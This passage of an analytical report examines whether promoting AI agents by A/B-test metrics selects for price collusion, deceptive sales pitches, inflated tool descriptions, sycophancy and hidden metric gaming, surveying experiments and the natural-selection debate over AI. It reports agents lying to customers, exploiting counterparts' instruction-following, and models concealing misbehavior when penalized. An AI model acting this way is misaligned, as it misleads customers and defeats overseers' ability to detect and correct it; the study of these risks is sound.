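The closest study to a promotion decision is by Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. It asks which trained pricing policy a firm would choose if it cared only about profit. The main experiment had four steps:

1. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents to set prices, which gave 1,000 policies.
2. They sorted policies by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they resisted an opponent that exploited them. This produced three groups: less collusive, collusive but exploitable, and robustly collusive.
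3. They combined these groups, and a group of untrained policies, with different speeds of further learning to form ten strategies. Policies from these strategies then played each other for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Policies that had trained together never met.
4. They looked for equilibria, meaning choices from which neither firm could gain by switching strategy alone.

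Collusive equilibria existed when both firms had a unit cost of 1. In one, both firms chose exploitable policies that kept learning quickly, and they captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. In another, which mixed three strategies, they captured about 50%. Collusion was weaker when both firms had a unit cost of 0.8, because lower costs made undercutting more attractive.

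When one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion no longer persisted. The lower-cost firm chose less collusive policies and undercut its rival, which mostly chose policies that were hard to exploit. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found strong collusion even when one firm's costs were twice the other's, but both firms there used the same algorithm with the same settings. Letting each firm pick its own policy removed much of the collusion.

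Luo and colleagues ran a smaller version with GPT-5 mini. They tested six combinations of prompt and past play, with four price levels and 50 rounds. Two combinations formed equilibria with nearly full collusion, and both gave the model a history of play against a cooperative opponent. With no such history and no strategic advice, the model usually charged the competitive price.

Selection could stop at an equilibrium, but a series of promotions might not reach it. The study's average scores suggest that the push toward collusion is weak. When both firms had costs of 1, the best collusive strategy beat the best less collusive one by only 1.5% of the competitive-to-monopoly gap against a randomly chosen strategy. For the lower-cost firm in the unequal market, the best less collusive strategy led by about 7%. Sampling noise could easily hide the 1.5% difference, so a firm's tests might detect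 the advantage of undercutting more readily than that of restraint.

Developers may also test a pricing agent in a simulated market where every seller runs the same variant. This test favors variants that avoid cutting prices, because a variant that cuts its price always meets a rival that does the same. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues that Garra repeated, total profits came closer to the monopoly level with the prompt that stressed long-run profit than with the one that mentioned undercutting. A developer who scored the prompts this way would promote the long-run prompt, even if it would lose to an undercutting rival in a real market. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* also gave both sellers the same prompt, which was rewritten automatically. The rewriting brought each seller's profit closer to the monopoly level, but total profit did not change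 significantly. A firm that chose prompts by total profit would have had little reason to promote the later ones.

### How the metric changes the direction

All the comparisons so far score variants on total profit. If the two sellers counted customers served instead, the $8 variant would win in three rows of the table and tie in the two where restraint wins on profit, so no design in the table would favor the higher price. If they used profit per order, the $10 variant would win every time. But profit per order can be gamed by overcharging, since a $12.50 variant would also win even if it drove away 30 of the seller's 50 customers and halved the seller's profit.

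When a firm scores variants on total profit, the most convenient test designs favor low prices. A test of a week or two often ends before a slow rival has reacted, and splitting products or customers within one market hides the profit lost to the reaction even when it comes. The correlation ρ between undercutting and the metric in the formula for the shift per test is then positive, so promotions gradually select for undercutting. Selection for supracompetitive prices requires a test that lets rivals respond to each variant separately, or rivals whose price changes happen to coincide with the firm's own. A firm that switched from two-week tests within one market to months-long tests across separate cities could reverse the direction of selection without changing its agents, metric or goal.

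## What negotiation and sales scores reward

Agents that bargain or write sales pitches can distort a test more directly than pricing agents can. They can influence the number the firm measures them against or what the customer believes.

### Savings against the first quote

Procurement agents buy a firm's supplies. Walmart uses agents from the negotiation software company Pactum to bargain over small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone also use such agents.

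Suppose a firm scores its procurement agents on the percentage they save against the supplier's first quote. Agent A lets slip that the order is urgent and the budget is generous, so the supplier first quotes $130 a unit, and A bargains the price down to $105. Agent B mentions competing offers, gets a first quote of $110, and settles at $100.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First quote | $130 | $110 |
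| Price paid | $105 | $100 |
| Saving against the first quote | 19% | 9% |
| Saving against last year's price of $110 | 5% | 9% |

The firm promotes A, which pays 5% more than B. It would have promoted A at any price up to $118. On orders where B would spend $10 million a year, A spends $10.5 million and reports savings of $2.5 million instead of $1 million.

A larger test doesn't remove this bias. Randomization gives both agents similar suppliers, but each agent can still influence the quotes it gets, because suppliers quote after the agent has started talking. The false saving is also easier to detect than the real loss. If the standard deviation across suppliers is 10 percentage points for savings and $10 for prices, the sample-size rule requires about 16 suppliers per variant to detect A's larger saving and about 64 to detect its higher price. The firm can remove the bias by using a baseline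 the agent can't influence, such as last year's price, or by collecting quotes before it assigns suppliers to agents.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a similar case from an experiment, in which an agent paid $900 for an iPhone that typically costs $1,000, although the buyer had hoped to spend $500. The agent saved 10% on the typical price but went $400 over the buyer's budget. In the same research, buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's tended to pay about 2% more than buyers with equally capable agents. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found large differences between models in the deals they got.

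### Price, deals closed and the other side's opinion

The largest body of evidence on negotiation styles comes from a 2025 competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). In it, 278 people from over 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that bargained with each other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Across all rounds, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. A language model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests).

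The table shows how each style related to several possible metrics, holding the other style constant.

| Metric | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of talks that end in a deal | Higher | Lower |
| Points per negotiation, several issues | Higher | No clear difference |
| Points per closed deal, several issues | Lower | Higher |
| Value claimed per negotiation, price only | Higher | Higher |
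| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No clear difference |

In negotiations over several issues, warmth raises an agent's score if the metric counts failed negotiations and lowers it if the metric leaves them out. In an invented example, a warm agent closes 80 of 100 deals at an average profit of $700, and a cold one closes 60 at $850. The cold agent earns more per closed deal, but the warm one earns more in total, $56,000 compared with $51,000. A firm that scores profit per closed deal therefore favors agents that let low-profit deals fail. The earlier agent that closed more deals by conceding too much made the opposite mistake. Profit per attempted deal ranks the agents correctly in both examples, at least if the firm's goal is profit on the deals at hand.

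These results are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The satisfaction ratings came from AI agents, although they correlated with human ratings at 0.58 in a validation study.

The choice of metric affects which agents rank highly. One of the best agents at claiming value tricked its counterparts into revealing their private limits, using a technique that exploits how language models follow instructions. It ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which lowered its overall ranking. The overall winner prepared systematically before each negotiation, earned the most points in the talks over several issues, and had the second-highest satisfaction rating. A firm could promote the overall winner on any of these metrics, but the first agent only on value claimed.

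A satisfaction score can also favor an agent that is kind only as a tactic. MIT Sloan describes an entrant called "Therapist 2.0", whose prompt told it to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well on both value claimed and satisfaction. Another entrant, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and drove away so many counterparts that it struggled to claim any value.

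Ruthlessness may lose fewer deals when the other side has very poor alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organizers, says in an interview with Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that such a counterpart may keep negotiating even when treated coldly or disrespectfully. If so, a huge retailer that tests agents on small suppliers could find that dominant agents get better prices and lose few deals. Its promotion decisions would then favor a style that lost deals in the competition.

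Some of the harm from a harsh negotiating style may appear only after the test. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite research in which people's satisfaction with one negotiation predicted better economic outcomes in the next. The competition had only one-off negotiations, so it could not measure this effect. They also note that earlier findings on human negotiators conflict. In one study, warmth hurt economic results when the two sides were dividing a fixed sum, while in another, displays of positive emotion helped close deals and win concessions.

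In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic ran four parallel markets, and participants exchanged the goods traded in one of them. In two of the markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

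The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale with 4 as perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A firm would promote Opus if it compared the models on price, but customer ratings would give it almost no basis for choosing.

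Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, and that explained almost all of the difference. As with the first quotes in procurement, ignoring the starting price would have overstated the effect of bargaining style. The trial was small, though, so it could have missed a modest effect.

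### Training on the winning pitch

None of these experiments measured whether the better-scoring agents were also more deceptive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did so for sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For sales, the procedure was:

1. The model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon.
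2. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, each chose the pitch they preferred.
3. El and Zou fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the majority's choice and the reasoning behind that pitch, and discarded the other.
4. The trained model wrote pitches for 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked them against the product descriptions for misrepresentation.

The table gives results for this method, including for other kinds of message. The last column shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%.

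| Model and task | Harm | Before | After | Relative change | Win rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% | +0.08 points |
| Llama, sales | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% | +6.26 points |
| Qwen, elections | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% | +2.41 points |
| Llama, elections | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% | +4.16 points |
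| Qwen, social media | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | +139% | +5.44 points |
| Llama, social media | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% | −15% | +2.82 points |

The relative changes look large because the starting rates are low. In the sales task, Qwen's 57% increase is a rise from about 9 misleading pitches per 1,024 to about 15. Llama's increase, from about 23 to 25, is well within the variation between the three runs of the check. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. The 14% rise came from a variant that also trained the model to predict the customers' comments.

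Llama's social media posts became more engaging and less false. With the variant that used comments, disinformation fell further, to 5.53%. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, so perhaps its falsehoods were the kind that put readers off, but the experiment doesn't establish why. In terms of the earlier model, gaming apparently correlated negatively with the metric for Llama's posts and positively for Qwen's.

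The direction of the effect also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, education and income instead of personality, the same method reduced disinformation in Qwen's posts by 12%. Misrepresentation in sales still rose for both models, but by less than the results varied between runs.

The rates allow a rough estimate of how often deception won, assuming the trained model misleads exactly as often as the winning pitches did. Keeping the better of two pitches would nearly double a rare behavior if misleading pitches always beat honest ones, and would leave its rate unchanged if they won half the time. By this estimate, misleading sales pitches won about 79% of their contests with honest ones for Qwen and 53% for Llama, while false posts won about 42% for Llama. Qwen's disinformation on social media more than doubled, which is more than keeping the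 better of two can explain. The excess could be due to chance, since the runs varied a good deal, but fine-tuning may also change a model in ways beyond copying the winners.

El and Zou compare their trained models with the untrained ones, so the changes they report include any side effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on pitches picked at random, as in the coin-toss firm, would help separate those side effects from the effects of selection. This matters most for Qwen's sales pitches, where misrepresentation rose but sales barely did.

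The gain in sales to simulated customers carried over to people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), human raters preferred the pitches of a Llama model trained with the variant that used comments.

A benchmark of customer-service agents provides some counter-evidence. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks that an agent knows what a customer is owed, such as a refund to the original card. It then gives the agent a business reason to deny the claim. The rate of lying varied widely across 18 models. Fine-tuning with rewards aligned to the business did not raise the rate beyond noise, while training for honesty lowered it.

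### From training to promotions

*Moloch's Bargain* suggests that winners of paired comparisons can be more deceptive than losers, which supports the second premise. But each training run used 1,024 choices, and a shop that runs 12 A/B tests a year would take 85 years to make that many. Since misrepresentation shifted by at most half a percentage point, a dozen choices would presumably have had no visible effect.

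Comparing the number of choices can mislead, though, because the choices differ in kind. Each choice in the experiment was between two pitches by the same model, and training then had to turn many small differences into a general habit. A promotion replaces the whole agent, so one decision can shift behavior by the full difference between two variants.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested keep-or-retire selection on prompts without any training. In each market, twenty agents solved arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In one version, agents earned 100 units per answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (roughly a word fragment) they wrote. Agents that ran out of money disappeared. A language model wrote each replacement's prompt by varying the prompt of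 one of the five most profitable survivors.

Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Agents that wrote less saved money but also skipped steps they needed to get the answer right. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none could have been trying to exploit it.

This experiment included a control that removed two random agents each round and gave their replacements prompts from random survivors. Accuracy in the control ended at 67%. Selection therefore accounts for most of the difference between 67% and 10%, which took only about 50 replacements per run to develop.

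Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that favored selection. Accuracy and the number of tokens had a correlation of about 0.8, and the market measured tokens exactly, without the noise of customers' choices. It also compared twenty prompts at a time, whereas most firms compare two. But a firm that scores a support or negotiation agent on cost per conversation could select for short, careless answers in the same way, and cost is one of the few metrics a firm can measure almost perfectly.

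### When a false claim wins

An agent that lies more does not necessarily win more. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid against each other for contracts, with another model as the client. Agents with explicit permission to deceive told more lies per session than agents without it, but in back-and-forth bidding the reported win rate was lower with permission in six of seven pairings and equal in the seventh. Agents without permission still lied in at least 80% of sessions, so these tests compare heavy lying with somewhat lighter lying, not with honesty.

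Results changed when the agents could rewrite their own strategies after seeing how a session went. Among agents allowed to deceive, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often. The rewriting may also have improved its bids in other ways, so the lies may not explain the higher win rate. This suggests that A/B tests may reject crudely deceptive agents but promote more skillful ones, and that an automatic prompt-writer could make an agent's deception more skillful.

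*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that false claims can help a seller get selected. The study used ten real data-gathering tools on each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram. An AI seller wrote each tool's description, and AI buyers chose between tools by reading the descriptions. The sellers' only instruction was to get selected more often. The researchers had run every tool on every question beforehand, so they knew which claims were true.

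Sellers running on all five models tested came to claim more than their tools could deliver, though the models differed greatly, as they did in the benchmarks of agents under performance targets. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. In the Gemini markets, each platform had four tools that could answer almost nothing, and buyers chose them between a quarter and two fifths of the time, compared with two fifths if they had picked at random. The buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%.

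If a vendor's tool is useless, a test scored on how often the tool is selected would probably favor the inflated description. Whether this counts as metric gaming depends on the vendor's goal. If buyers pay per use and never learn that the tool is useless, the vendor gains from false claims at their expense, much as it would from a price above the competitive level. If disappointed buyers stop coming back, the vendor loses too, and the number of selections was a poor measure of its success.

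Making sellers pay for false claims can change which behavior succeeds. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online sellers under financial pressure. Adding warranties to a reputation system cut deception to almost zero when the pressure came from higher platform fees or debt, but during price wars deception stayed about as common as with reputation alone. A firm can build a similar penalty into its metric by subtracting refunds and returns from sales, if the test runs long enough for customers to send things back.

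## How often engineers override the metric, and whether that is enough

The fifth premise is that engineers do not undo the effects of selection. People write the challengers, read the results and can refuse to promote a winner, so opponents of the selection argument compare promotion to breeding rather than to evolution in the wild. Philosophers and biologists have debated this comparison since 2023, mostly in relation to AI systems far more autonomous than a shop's discount agent.

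### Natural selection or domestication

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and that competition will then favor selfish ones. Companies and governments adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it tends to perform better, and developers copy it more. Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it spreads an agent's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Metric gaming needs no intention either, but it covers much milder behavior, such as giving needless discounts that cost the shop money, which an agent can do without any drive to survive.

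Hendrycks's standard for inheritance is easy to meet. Engineers meet it even when they train a model from scratch, because they reuse architectures and data that worked before. The speed of change depends on the number of generations, not years. Future AIs might pass through many generations in minutes, but the shop runs 12 tests a year, which allows at most 12 generations.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. They argue that processes that meet these minimal conditions can still differ in how Darwinian they are. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a *Darwinian space*. Its dimensions measure how closely a population resembles textbook natural selection. The table applies the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss to a firm's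 agents.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | Agents that a firm promotes and retires |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Engineers, or a prompt-writer aiming at a score |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | From one comma to a new base model |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From the last winner, but also from other teams and firms |
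| Success depends on the variant's own traits | Largely | As far as the test is reliable |
| Who selects | Nobody | People who read a metric |

Noise in A/B tests makes promotion less Darwinian, because more of a variant's success is accidental. But Boudry and Friederich care most about who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are docile because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of starting from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then drawing conclusions that hold only when nobody guides the selection. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

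They also don't think competition has to favor dangerous products. Airlines compete partly on safety, and a serious accident can help bankrupt one, so flying has become safer. This works because passengers and regulators notice crashes. But few people outside the shop would notice if its agent gave away too much, and the shop's customers would have no reason to object.

The comparison with dogs is a better reply to Hendrycks than to the argument about metrics. A breeder who wants docile dogs can watch for aggression, but a firm that wants long-run profit often promotes agents on a different measure, such as the closing rate, and gets agents that close deals. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Even if people make every promotion decision, so that a firm's agents are fully domesticated, the agents can still come to game the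 metric more.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. Promotion by metric is a breeder scenario, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have less faith in breeders than Boudry and Friederich do. A press release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives two reasons. Farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect whether people could control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control. Imperfect control also selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

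*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), written after Boudry objected in a published commentary, adds that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics.

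Boudry also argues that a language model only appears to deceive, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. A/B tests are an exception. If false claims raise a sales agent's closing rate, the variant that makes them is more likely to get all the traffic. Its spread then depends on deceiving people, even if it has no desires.

Boudry and Friederich argue that for deception to build up in a Darwinian way, each generation would also have to be slightly worse than the last without prompting designers to select against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. Metric gaming might meet this condition because the steps can be so small. With ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.25 (the weak case from earlier), the shop's discount rate rises by only 0.12 percentage points per test on average, which nobody would notice from one version to the next.

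### When deceiving the evaluator pays

Harris's model of AI systems that design their own successors makes the danger of deception precise. People give each system resources for reproduction according to its fitness, which has one part that comes from genuine capability and another that comes from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Harris makes three main assumptions:

- The two parts add up and evolve independently, so a deceptive system is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor.
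- Fitness has an upper limit.
- Every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which is as fit as the original and only ever copies itself.

Harris proves that average capability and average deception then both converge to the highest levels the systems can reach, even if deception contributes very little to fitness. The locked copies preserve good designs, which pushes average total fitness toward its maximum. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3. The total can reach 13 only when both are at their maximum, so a population whose average approaches 13 must approach the maximum on both.

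Firms roughly meet the third assumption, because they keep old versions and can restore them. The first assumption is more doubtful. If the most deceptive design scored 6 for capability and 3 for deception, an honest design that scored 10 for capability alone would beat it. The theorem also describes what happens after unlimited generations with noise-free scores, so it can't predict the result of a dozen A/B tests.

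To avoid selecting for deception, Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgment. Harris concedes that systems could still exploit flaws in those criteria, but argues that deceiving evaluators would no longer help them.

Commercial agents benefit less from this remedy because many of their metrics, such as closing rates, savings against a first quote and token costs, are already objective. An agent can improve any of these without deceiving anybody at the firm. A closing rate also depends on what customers believe, so an agent judged by it instead of by a manager's opinion is no longer rewarded for fooling the manager but can still be rewarded for fooling customers.

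An objective test can still be cheated. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests. This is harder to do in an A/B test, because the agent is already serving real customers.

Objective metrics can improve when a product gets worse. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave people in one experiment very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads. Both figures were accurate, and judging by either one, the broken version was a big success.

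Microsoft's experimenters overruled the metrics because they could see that the search results were bad and knew that a bug was responsible. They argued for judging Bing by sessions per user instead, since a good search engine should answer people in fewer queries but bring them back more often. The problem was easy to spot because the effect was so large. A change that made results only slightly worse and raised revenue by 1% would have looked like a success.

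### How much intervention cancels selection

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to govern until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. The pairwise model of promotion gives some thresholds for intervention.

In the weak case, selection raises gaming by 0.06 × s per test, where s is the typical difference in gaming between challenger and incumbent. Engineers can offset this by writing challengers that game slightly less than the incumbent on average. If the average challenger games less by b × s and the firm promotes half of its challengers, gaming falls by b × s/2 per test, which cancels the effect of selection when b = 0.12. In the shop, where s is 2 percentage points, the share of sessions in which the average challenger offers discounts would have to be only 0.24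 percentage points lower than the incumbent's.

An engineer could also offset selection with one larger correction a year. Selection raises the discount rate by about 1.4 points over the shop's 12 tests in a year, so an edit that lowers the rate by 1.4 points would cancel the increase, if the edit goes live without having to win a test.

Engineers can also veto winning challengers, starting with those that game most. The table shows how much of either intervention would bring the average rise in gaming to zero in the weak and strong cases.

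| Intervention that cancels selection | ρ = 0.3, r = 0.25 | ρ = 0.8, r = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean in the challengers, if gaming less costs no score | 0.12 × s | 0.57 × s |
| Lean in the challengers, if gaming less lowers the score | 0.12 × s | 0.90 × s |
| Share of winners to veto | 6% | 44% |

The figures for the weak case strongly support opponents of the selection argument. The shop promotes about six challengers a year, so one well-chosen veto every three years would be enough. In the strong case, engineers would have to reject nearly half the winners, or write challengers that game the metric much less and therefore tend to lose.

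Vetoes cancel selection only if engineers aim them at gaming. If engineers overrule the metric at random in 10% of tests, by promoting the loser or rejecting the winner, selection keeps 80% of its strength, because a random override rate of v multiplies that strength by 1 − 2v. The veto figures also assume that engineers rank variants perfectly by how much they game. If their ranking correlates with true gaming at 0.5, they need to veto about 13% of winners in the weak case instead of 6%.

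Challengers can also game more than the incumbent on average, for example if an automatic prompt-writer is optimized for a high score. If the average difference is 0.12 × s, gaming in the weak case rises twice as fast as it would through selection alone.

### Gaming that engineers can't see

Engineers can correct only the gaming they recognize. Suppose 100 variants game the metric, 80 of them visibly and 20 in ways engineers can't detect. If engineers catch 90% of the visible ones, 8 visible and 20 hidden ones remain. The number of gaming variants falls by 72%, but the hidden share rises from 20% to 71%. If engineers derive new variants from these in the same proportions and again catch 90% of the visible ones, the hidden share reaches 96%.

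The problem may be small even if a high share of gaming is hidden, because there may be little gaming left. Suppose a fifth of the variation in gaming is hidden, and hidden gaming raises the score no more than visible gaming does. Selection then acts on the hidden part a fifth as strongly as on gaming overall. In the shop, the hidden part would add about 0.3 percentage points to the discount rate in a year in the weak case, and 1.4 points in the strong case. A preference against visible gaming would not reduce this increase.

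Hendrycks writes that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because some people behave well only when they might get caught. An agent could end up with the same pattern without any planning. For example, if engineers only audit conversations that end in a complaint, variants that are generous to satisfied customers will pass the audit.

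Stronger penalties can make concealment more common. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model people who restrict AI systems that appear to serve only their own replication. When people judge imperfectly, selection favors genuine compliance only if penalties fall in a middle range. Weak penalties don't discourage the unwanted behavior, while very strong ones make it more rewarding to look compliant or to evade control. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping.

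A firm could run into the same problem by strictly limiting its agent's use of the discount tool. A variant that gives customers refunds or free shipping instead would stay within the limit and might keep most of its advantage on the metric.

Checking also takes effort, so in Lo and Zhao's model, when everyone shares equally in the benefits of well-behaved AI, selection favors people who leave the checking to others. Businesses that rent the same support agent may be similarly tempted to skip audits, since each would benefit from an audit that another paid for. In the model, good behavior established through restrictions also gradually erodes once people lift them, unless something else continues to reward it.

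### What firms and cities did with their test results

We found no published count of how often engineers overrule the metric for AI agents. Individual decisions tend to become public when something goes wrong, so the public cases can show how overrides happen but not how common they are.

The clearest example is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that the company's evaluations and A/B tests had favored the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they had not flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. OpenAI chose to rely on the good scores despite the testers' subjective doubts, and released the update.

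OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later, after users complained publicly. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the company now considers the launch a mistake. OpenAI thus relied on the metric to promote the update and on human judgment to roll it back.

According to The Decoder, one cause of the sycophancy was training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal. Selection among variants did not create the sycophancy, but the case supports the second and third premises because a sycophantic variant did well in an A/B test and the company promoted it despite its testers' doubts.

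The GPT‑4o rollback shows that engineers can intervene quickly when gaming is obvious. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The flattery was blatant enough for many of them to notice within days, but a milder version might have stayed. Major updates were also rare. Willison (2025) counts five in the year or so after the model's launch. At that rate, selection in the weak case would take 28 years to catch up with drift, so the model's character depended far more on how OpenAI trained each update than on selection among them.

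Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and said behavioral problems would block future launches. In effect, it added a guardrail against sycophancy, but not against problems nobody has yet thought to measure.

Managers may also override a metric because they expect public attention. In its 2023 antitrust complaint against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that the company's pricing algorithm, Nessie, predicted where rivals would follow a price increase and raised those prices, earning Amazon more than $1 billion. Amazon allegedly switched Nessie off repeatedly when it expected more public attention, such as during Prime Day and the holiday season, and switched it back on afterwards. Amazon disputes this account, saying that the project was meant to keep price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, that it did not work as intended,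 and that the company abandoned it years ago.

If the FTC is right, Amazon's managers weighed profit against the risk of being noticed, and chose profit whenever that risk was low. High prices that raise profit are not metric gaming, but the episode shows that a rollback doesn't always select against the behavior it stops, because a variant that comes back unchanged after each pause has only lost some traffic for a while.

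Organizations also fail to act on their test results because of inertia. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials of letters and other messages that 30 US cities had sent to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and stronger evidence did not make adoption much more likely. The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending that type of message before the trial. Cities adopted the change in 67% of trials on existing types of message, compared with 12% of trials on new ones.

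If a firm adopted only 27% of its winners, regardless of how much they gamed, selection would be at 27% of its full strength. Drift would also weaken, but by less, so in the weak case selection would need about 520 tests instead of 140 to match drift. If test results had no influence on what the firm adopted, there would be no selection for gaming, as in the coin-toss firm.

City governments are probably a poor guide to firms that use AI agents. Promoting an agent takes only a configuration change, and the agent is already in use, much like the messages that cities were already sending. At an adoption rate of 67%, selection in the weak case would need about 210 tests.

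### Whether a correction reaches the disposition

An engineer who finds a problem can restore an older variant or patch the current one. A rollback removes everything new in the current variant, including gaming nobody has noticed, but it also removes real improvements. It leaves any gaming that the older variant already had. A patch, such as a line in the prompt that forbids discounts for annoyed customers, keeps the improvements but stops only the behavior the engineer thought to mention.

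Training experiments suggest that corrections aimed at particular failures often don't carry over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas. Training directly on similar cases improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act.

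These results show that an intervention can change behavior well beyond the situations it covers, but the most obvious intervention may not. If a firm trained its agent to avoid discounts like last month's bad ones, the agent would probably give fewer of them, but the firm could not conclude that the agent had become less eager to please customers at the firm's expense in other ways.

Jack Lindsey is more pessimistic about training in general. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that only some methods generalize.

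Firms that rent a model can often change only the prompt. In CoffeeBench, one sentence about audits or fraud stopped the sham coffee swaps, but this doesn't show that it would stop other schemes. Engineers may also look for problems in the wrong place. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, models manipulated data far more often in a report for a journal than in one for a grant renewal. A firm that checked only the grant reports would have found little to correct.

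A narrow patch therefore has to be stronger to have the same overall effect. In the weak case, a reduction of 0.24 points, averaged across all sessions, cancels selection. If the shop's patches work only with annoyed customers, who account for a fifth of sessions, the reduction in those sessions has to be 1.2 points.

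## Whether the effects of successive promotions add up

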